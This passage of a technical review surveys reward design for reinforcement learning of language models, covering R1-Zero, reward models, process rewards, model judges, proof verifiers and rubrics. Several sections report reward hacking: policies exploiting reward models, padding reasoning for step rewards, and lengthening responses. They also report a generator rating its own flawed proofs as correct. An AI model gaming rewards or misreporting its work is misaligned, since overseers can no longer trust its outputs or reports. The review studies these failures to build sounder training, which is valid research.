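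False positives are more dangerous. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that systematic false positives can make training stall or collapse, and that the pattern of errors matters more than their overall rate. Weak tests are one source of false positives. For example, a function that returns $n$ when $n$ is 0 or 1, and 55 for everything else, passes all three Fibonacci tests above. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek sought stronger tests for contest problems whose official tests were not public. DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests and chose tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions.

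Wrong answer keys cause both kinds of error at once. If the stored answer is a misprint that the policy never produces, every response earns 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A wrong key does harm when it contains a mistake that the policy sometimes makes too, because training then reinforces that mistake. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on models built at NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found scanning and parsing errors in a large public set of mathematics problems. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept only the problems where the majority answer matched the key. This probably also removed some hard problems whose keys were right.

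If the aim is to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached by guessing is also a false positive. Wang and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions for this reason, while DeepSeek trained on 22,000 of them. Both left out proofs because they are hard to check.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained a model called R1-Zero with rule-checked rewards alone. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. R1-Zero earned two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, regardless of how it reasoned.

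DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement but did not keep it close to the base model. This much freedom would have encouraged overoptimisation if the reward had been learned.

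DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often mark a correction, became five to seven times as common. Accuracy also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from allowing longer responses.

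Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because the finished R1 model solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which came out after its training. DeepSeek believes the base model already had substantial potential for reasoning because it had seen a lot of mathematics and code in pre-training. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training adds new abilities or makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

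DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to score either outcomes or individual steps in reasoning tasks, because it had observed that policies learn to exploit these models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models to counter this would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated training.

The earlier DeepSeek-V3 was built from the same base model with more conventional SFT and reinforcement learning. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares responses to open-ended requests, V3 scored 70.0 and R1-Zero 24.7.

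### Reward models return for helpfulness

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in several stages to get a model people could use. The table shows how the scores changed, with R1-Zero for comparison. Dev1 to Dev3 are the intermediate models, and ArenaHard is another test of open-ended requests scored by a model judge.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
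|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-checked rewards only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Rule-checked rewards, including one for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples, about three quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Rule-checked rewards, with reward models added near the end | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

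The last stage used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs, judging each one four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the model would not learn to favour length. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

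Scores on open-ended tasks improved most in this stage, by 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard. Some of that gain may only reflect scoring better with model judges, since the prompt that DeepSeek-V3 used for labelling followed ArenaHard's format. DeepSeek calls the improvements in mathematics and code marginal, which fits the AIME score but not the 283-point rise on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. That rise isn't evidence that the reward models improved programming, because rule-checked training on code continued during this stage.

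An experiment in the supplement suggests the opposite. As the model trained on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to systematic biases in the reward model. But the graph doesn't include an independent measure of helpfulness, so we can't tell from it whether the answers became less helpful. An alignment tax like InstructGPT's, with real gains in helpfulness and losses elsewhere, would produce the same two curves. DeepSeek responded by limiting preference rewards to the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

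*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover R1, argues that this order was necessary because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and preference rewards become feasible only after earlier stages have made those skills stable.

### Scoring each step

A reward for the final answer gives little guidance about the working. If a twenty-step solution goes wrong at step 14, plain GRPO penalises the thirteen good steps as much as the bad one. Process reward models are meant to solve this by scoring every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total reward as a sum over steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$:

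$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

The best-known early work is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which released a dataset of step-level labels called PRM800K and showed that such labels can improve mathematical reasoning. But step-level labels are harder to collect than final answers, and a badly specified step score is easier to exploit. For example, if the step scores are summed, a policy can gain by padding its reasoning, because ten steps that score 0.9 each earn 9, while twenty steps that score 0.8 each earn 16. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process rewards can lead to unstable training and needlessly long reasoning.

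Long reasoning also makes individual steps hard to judge. DeepSeek points out that PPO's value model has to predict the final reward from a partial response, even though the policy may later revise or contradict that part. A process reward model has much the same problem, because a wrong step may do no harm if the policy later corrects it.

Researchers still develop process rewards, but many now derive them from checked outcomes instead of collecting labels for each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes two approaches. In one, an outcome reward model's log probabilities for each token serve as "implicit" step rewards. In the other, a network estimates the chance of eventual success from each point in the solution. If a step lowers that chance from 50% to 10%, it is probably a mistake. When the reward for each step is the change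 in this chance, the total reward depends only on where the solution starts and ends, so adding unnecessary steps doesn't increase it. But estimating the chance can require generating many continuations from each point, which takes a lot of compute.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists further variants, including process reward models that reason in words and others for images and multi-turn agents. It treats learned reward models as a supplement to outcome checks. Posterior GRPO rewards the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct, so reasoning that looks good can't make up for a wrong result. PRIME keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. This addresses part of DeepSeek's objection but adds training work.

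### RLHF before mathematics

Nemotron-Cascade reverses R1's order and puts RLHF first. Wang and colleagues started from base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on responses from larger models, mainly DeepSeek's. They then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, one kind of task at a time. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without long reasoning:

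| After this stage | Source of the reward | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 72-billion-parameter reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | Rule check | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer match | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
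| Contest programming | Tests | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | Mainly a model judge | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

RLHF improved LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming, by 10.5 points, although its prompts included no contest problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition and rambling, which let the model finish its reasoning within the length limit. SFT on the larger models' reasoning had already given this model a high AIME score before RLHF began, so the order of training does not contradict the survey's argument about fragile skills.

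Their experiments also show where a learned reward becomes unreliable. RLHF was often unstable on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they used only prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics and contest programming prompts, because they could check those answers more reliably in later stages. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, roughly as much as the RLHF stage later added.

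The size of the reward model mattered too. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses, and training collapsed early unless the researchers added safeguards such as a KL penalty and limits on extreme rewards. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable and training needed none of these safeguards. The larger model also raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 3%, but changed results on code by less than 1%. It handled unfamiliar responses better, but the researchers still did not rely on it everywhere, as the ban on mathematics prompts shows.

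Rules had their own failure in the instruction-following stage. A badly written summary can earn full reward for staying under 300 words, and in early experiments this kind of training made general responses worse. For the models that always reason at length, the researchers used the rule as a gate and the reward model to rank what passed:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat R_{\text{RM}}) & \text{if the response meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

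Here $\hat R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score relative to the other responses in the group. A response that breaks any constraint gets no reward, however good it is, while one that meets them all can get up to twice the basic reward if it is also well written.

In the software repair stage, running each proposed fix would have been too slow at the intended scale, so a 72-billion-parameter model estimated whether the fix was equivalent to one written by a person. In a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter model, using the model's estimates as the reward raised the share of problems solved from 38.8% to 42.3%, compared with 41.2% for a reward based on textual similarity.

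### How much of the gain came from learned rewards?

Learned rewards account for a surprisingly large share of the 8-billion-parameter model's total gains across all stages. RLHF contributes 10.5 of the 14.4 points gained on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 of the 7.3 gained on AIME 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, RLHF and the model judge together contribute 7.7 of the 11.1 points gained.

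The sum depends on the order of the stages, however. Whichever stage came first would have had the most rambling to remove, and the mathematics stage also began with a tight length limit meant to shorten the reasoning. A simple penalty for unfinished responses might have produced part of the RLHF gain without any judgement of quality, because training cut responses off at 12,000 tokens and unfinished ones usually scored low.

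The model also had much of its reasoning ability before any reinforcement learning of its own. It scored 72.8 on AIME 2025 after being trained to imitate models such as an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of where long reasoning came from, since it gained 62 points on AIME 2024 without any learned reward. These results suggest that most of the advance in mathematics came from training a strong base model with rule-checked rewards. Learned rewards made reasoning more concise and answers more useful, which could raise coding scores by many points.

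This estimate is based on open models from 2025. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, but the labs behind the leading closed models do not publish how much of their gains came from each kind of reward.

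## Can a learned judge drive gains where no rule can check the answer?

When no program can check the answer, as with an essay plan or a mathematical proof, the reward has to come from a learned judge, and a judge usually grades the finished model too. If both judges favour the same superficial features, a model that has learned to produce them will look more capable than it is. The most convincing experiments therefore used reference answers or human experts to grade the finished model.

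### Planning before everyday answers

Learning to reason about mathematics doesn't automatically help a model with everyday requests. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics with ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a set of 1,024 user requests, and the reasoning models did worse. The researchers then tried training a model to reason about everyday requests directly, with an ordinary preference reward model as the judge. They call this reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The policy writes a plan $z$ and then a response $y$, and the judge sees only the request $x$ and the response:

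$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The judge was an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the Skywork series, trained on preference data. It scored only the response, not the plan that preceded it. A plan became more likely when the response that followed it scored better than the others in its group.

Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 6,000 plans and responses written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real conversations. As a baseline, they trained matching models with the same prompts, responses and reward model but without the plans. These are the results for their best model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

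| | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard 2 | Creative writing | PopQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 | 36.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| After SFT with plans | 14.3 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 78.7 | 32.5 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| SFT and RLHF, no plans | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 | 71.7 | 61.2 |
| SFT and RLMT | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 | 34.0 | 70.0 | 57.1 |

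WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100. Language models graded the first four tests. PopQA and MMLU-Redux compare factual answers with a key, and IFEval checks whether responses obey simple instructions such as avoiding commas.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model greatly raised all three chat scores, and planning added another 8 points to their average. Planning made little difference to creative writing, where most of the improvement came from imitating Gemini. When training started from the Llama base model instead, the version without plans wrote better stories.

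The results differ on tests with answer keys. Bhaskar and colleagues report small gains in general knowledge over the baseline without plans, but compared with the original model, RLMT left the MMLU-Redux score unchanged and lowered the PopQA score. The IFEval score fell by 18.5 points. The researchers attribute this drop to the reward model, because a model of general preference has difficulty detecting whether a response obeyed an instruction about commas.

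The chat gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting one reward model's quirks, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. AlpacaEval also corrected for length and ArenaHard for style, and WildBench used a separate checklist for each request. But all these judges could still favour thorough, well-organised answers, and no people compared the responses. The comparison between RLMT and the baseline is more reliable than the total gain, because both policies trained against the same reward model. However, planning could still have helped the RLMT policy produce the kind of answer that judges in general favour.

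The choice of reward model mattered more than planning did. With the Llama base model, RLMT raised the chat average from 11.5 to 35.4, but only to 14.8 when the researchers switched to ArmoRM, another 8-billion-parameter reward model. Shang and colleagues had used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality. A newer Skywork model raised the chat average to 39.0 but damaged performance on questions with definite answers, with the policy's MMLU-Redux score falling from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7.

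### Judges that reason about mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because researchers can hide the answer key from the judge and use it only to grade the finished model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues ran such a test at Meta with a model judge.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge started as Qwen3-32B. To train the judge, the researchers had the policy write 16 responses to each problem in a set with complex answers, such as equations and matrices. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response correct or incorrect. The judge then read a problem and one response, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It earned a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. This stage used 18,774 examples, balanced between correct and incorrect responses. Unlike the Skywork reward models, which learned to predict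 preference, this judge learned to predict whether a response was correct.

The policy then trained on 3,000 problems with rewards from this judge or from one of several alternatives. The researchers ran the comparison once with problems that a rule-based checker called Math-Verify could not reliably grade, and once with problems that it could. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions with numerical answers:

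| Source of the reward | Sees the reference answer? | Hard-to-check problems | Easy-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Skywork V2 scalar reward model | No | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| Math-Verify rule check | Yes | 35.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | No | 41.3 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | No | 41.9 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4 | 41.2 |
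| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2 | 40.9 |

The final test used numerical answers that did not depend on the judge, so the policy could not have raised its score just by learning to produce answers the judge rated highly. The trained judge added eight points on the hard-to-check problems. The scalar reward model added less than a point, and another reward model built specifically for mathematics did about as well as the scalar one.

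The trained judge beat the rule-based Math-Verify by almost eight points on the hard-to-check problems, but the researchers had selected those problems because rules fail on them. On easy-to-check problems, where Math-Verify works properly, the judge's lead shrank to about 1.5 points. The judge's main advantage is that it makes more problems usable for training. Training on hard-to-check problems with the judge gave a score of 43.4, while training on easy-to-check ones with the rule gave 39.6. A judge can also read the whole solution and penalise a right answer that came from bad reasoning, which a rule that only checks the final answer can't do.

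The trained judge also produced a better policy than GPT-OSS-120B did. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the same research, attributes this to training the judge on the policy's own responses, which raised its accuracy on such responses by 10 percentage points. The researchers trained two more judges in the same way, one on responses from a Llama model and the other on responses from the larger Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on responses like those they had trained on, but neither produced a better policy. A judge that has learned to spot one model's mistakes may miss the different mistakes another model makes.

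The result is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. GPT-OSS-120B has more parameters in total, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its own. And almost all of the trained judge's lead over the same model with only a prompt comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the trained judge's policy scored 33.3 and the prompted judge's policy scored 26.7. On the other four competitions, they averaged 45.9 and 45.7. The lead over GPT-OSS-120B depends less on HMMT and is still 2.6 points without it. On physics problems, which neither policy had trained on and which OpenAI's o3 graded against an answer key, the trained judge's policy scored 18.8 and the prompted judge's policy scored 16.5.

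The judge was also almost 20 times the policy's size, so part of the gain may be a larger model's knowledge passing to a smaller one through the scores. One experiment ruled this out by having Qwen3-1.7B judge its own responses. Its average rose from 35.2 to 38.8, so a model can gain something from its own judgement. But training this small judge did not make it more accurate, and the policy trained against it reached only 37.8. Meta concludes that the largest gains require a judge clearly more capable than the policy.

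Training with a poor judge can leave a model worse than it started. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on problems with complex answers. They gave each judge the reference answer, so it only had to decide whether two expressions were equivalent. The model averaged 13.3 across their tests before training, 31.8 after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and 16.3 with Math-Verify. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, the average fell to 9.5, and the AIME 2024 score dropped from 12.5 to 0.4. On 168 difficult cases with human labels, 17% of the answers that the small checker accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

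The evidence was weaker for everyday requests. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B compare pairs of its own responses and score each from 0 to 10. Training on these scores raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.5% to 43.9%, while training against Skywork V2, a scalar reward model, gave 43.0%. On creative writing, the self-judged policy did slightly worse than one trained against a different scalar reward model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these results, so the graders differed from the training judge but were still language models.

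### Does a calibrated judge produce a better policy?

A judge can be accurate and still give badly calibrated probabilities, for instance if only 60% of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested whether better calibration improves the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company built the judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added layer that outputs a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The judge was asked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. It saw the problem and the response but no reference answer, and it wrote no reasoning.

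The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because language models often favour an option for its position. They then adjusted the averaged probability $p$ with two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

They fitted the constants to 1,024 labelled responses from other models and kept them fixed during reinforcement learning. The simpler judge in their comparison used the same underlying model, prompt and adjustment, but took its probability directly from the model's next-token prediction.

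All the policies started from Qwen3-1.7B and trained for 100 steps on the same problems. The test, MATH500, used reference answers:

| Reward | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Simpler judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve after reinforcement learning even when the rewards are uninformative. Here that effect was small, so most of the gain came from the judge's verdicts. The calibrated judge also matched the answer key almost exactly.

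But these results don't show that better calibration made a better policy. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the simpler judge, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.1, and each policy came from a single training run. When the researchers tested one unchanged model twice, its scores differed by almost a point. They make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

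The calibrated judge had about half the simpler judge's calibration error on the policy's responses, and it more often ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. This made little difference, partly because in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no correct answer to rank above a wrong one.

The judge became overconfident when the researchers trained new policies on 1,758 harder problems, which the original model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The reward combined the judge's verdict on the answer with partial credit based on where the judge located the first mistake. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. The policy trained on this reward scored 74.1 on MATH500, compared with 75.3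 for the one trained with the answer key, a difference also within the noise.

The judge's calibration also transferred poorly to programming. In a separate test, only 74% of the answers it rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor think this is because a model that reads a program without running it can't identify the unusual input that makes the program fail.

### Can a learned reward improve mathematical proofs?

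In both experiments with numerical tests, developers could in principle have used an answer key. Proofs are harder to check because every step has to be valid and there may be no final value to match. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning when it trained R1, because policies exploited them. Later in 2025 it built one for proofs, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes.

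Their verifier reads a problem, a proof and a grading guide. It lists the errors it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier earned

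$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it used the required format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because it divides by zero. A verifier that overlooks the division but invents an error elsewhere also gives a 0, and earns full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' grades of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the same meta-verifier that helped set the reward also measured this improvement.

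The model that writes proofs, called the generator, had to assess its own work too. It wrote a proof followed by a self-assessment, and its reward combined the two:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ now measures how closely the generator's score for itself matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the quality of the self-assessment. If every accurate self-assessment has a quality of 1, the rewards are:

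| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it unreported, and a much higher reward for fixing the flaw before finishing. This addressed a problem the researchers had seen earlier, when the generator tended to label its proofs correct even though the verifier could easily find errors in them.

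The verifier and generator then improved in turns, and in the last two rounds automated checks replaced the mathematicians' labels.

For competition problems, the finished model searched extensively. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight assessments, and wrote a new proof from each pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

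| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human participant |

The first two results were at gold-medal level, which is strong evidence that a learned judge can be reliable enough for hard reasoning. During the search, the model made thousands of attempts to pass its own verification, which could easily have produced proofs that only looked right. But the mathematicians also accepted the proofs that passed all 64 checks. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real errors in its proofs.

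These results don't show how much of the performance came from reinforcement learning against the verifier, because Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a model that had skipped the proof training. The base model and the search could account for much of it. But the search relied on learned verification to choose proofs and find errors, so the learned judge contributed even if the generator's first attempts improved only a little. A much larger teacher might explain Meta's result, but it can't explain this one, because each round's generator started from the verifier's own parameters. Mathematicians did, however, supply the original standard of correctness.

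The evidence about single attempts is weaker. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier did the grading. This gave it an advantage, because it was trained to score well with that verifier. On a separate benchmark of 60 proofs graded by experts, DeepSeekMath-V2 with its full search beat Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. However, DeepSeek's experts graded its own model, while the other scores came from the benchmark's creators.

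### Rubrics

Proofs have a demanding but widely shared standard. For most other open-ended work, developers have to spell out what counts as good, and a rubric does this as a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the works that Agnihotri and Kapoor credit with extending reinforcement learning beyond tasks with an exact checker. In a simple version, a model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

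$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user asks for advice on growing vegetables on a shaded balcony:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends vegetables that tolerate shade | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that pots need drainage | 3 | Not met | Met |
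| Says when to plant | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

If the criteria had equal weights, both responses would earn 0.67 and training would not favour the one with the right vegetables. The rubric also has no criterion that penalises bad recommendations, so a response that recommended sun-loving tomatoes as well as shade-tolerant lettuce could earn full marks. Splitting the judgement into small questions makes each one easier to answer and lets developers see why a response scored as it did, but it moves much of the difficulty into writing the rubric.

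Several recent methods therefore use models to write and improve rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric for each request for up to ten rounds, using comparisons between pairs of responses. The rubric then stays fixed during training, and GPT-4.1-mini judges responses on each criterion. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also trains the rubric writer with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of long research reports, a policy trained with the resulting rubrics did better than policies trained with general human-written rubrics or with rubrics written by GPT-5. That ranking depends on the benchmark's criteria for a good report as well as on the training, so it doesn't establish that readers would find the reports more accurate or useful.

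Another comparison favoured a scalar reward model over checklists, but it can't show that the type of reward made the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a Qwen model that other researchers had trained with checklists. It averaged 32.1 on the four chat and writing tests, up from 29.8 for the model it started from. Their own version of the same model, trained with RLMT, averaged 48.3, but it had also learned from Gemini's plans and responses. Their baseline without plans, which had also imitated Gemini, averaged 42.0.

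Developers of large models have adopted rubrics anyway. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. For chat and role-play, GLM-5's criteria include creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue. Developers of leading models evidently consider rubrics worthwhile, but the survey notes that they often document these practices only partially, so we can't infer from their use how much rubrics add.

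### Spending more computation on each judgement

A scalar reward model computes each score in one pass through the network, while a model judge can use more computation by reasoning for longer, comparing more responses or giving several verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor summarise how some developers use such judges. DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for judging a response, then a critique, and combines the votes from several such attempts. Kimi K2 critiques its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against a rubric. In its successor, Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament. DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses guided by a rubric.

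As with ensembles of reward models, voting helps only if the mistakes differ. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right 90% of the time. But if the judge is always right about 70% of the responses and always wrong about the other 30%, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

A judge can also use the extra computation to compare responses with each other. Grading eight responses separately takes eight judgements. Comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others in both orders takes 14, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. When Meta compared such methods on everyday requests, more judgements kept improving the results on hard prompts, but on the other prompts the benefit mostly levelled off at pairwise comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests as well.

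More computation doesn't remove the need to reduce the verdicts to a reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presses a point already made against the Bradley-Terry model, that one scalar score cannot represent every dimension of quality. Suppose a judge ranks three responses on three criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
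| Brevity | C | A | B |

If the judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three criteria (accuracy, clarity and brevity), A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each response wins one comparison and loses one, so all three receive the same average score. GRPO would then get no training signal from them, although A is the most accurate and C the least. Keeping a separate score for each criterion would preserve that difference, but even with a more capable judge, developers would still have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to clarity and brevity when updating the policy.

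## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities, and how do its gains grow with compute?

R1-Zero made a large gain in single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, but its base model might have been able to solve the same problems with more attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models more attempts at each problem and compared them with versions trained on rule-checked rewards.

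### Base models catch up

For mathematics, the researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested coding and visual reasoning, where training had started from already fine-tuned models. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models matched them and usually solved more. On Minerva, whose answers are hard to guess, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

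Two problems are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose algebra solves problem A, while only patient enumeration solves problem B. Training makes the model choose algebra more often, so its success rate rises from 30% to 90% on A and falls from 4% to 0.1% on B:

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% |
| 8 | 61% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 53% |
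| 1,024 | 100% | 82% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once. It can still solve problem B, and almost certainly would in 10,000 attempts, so a lower pass@k doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability.

Yue and colleagues followed one run in detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
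|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

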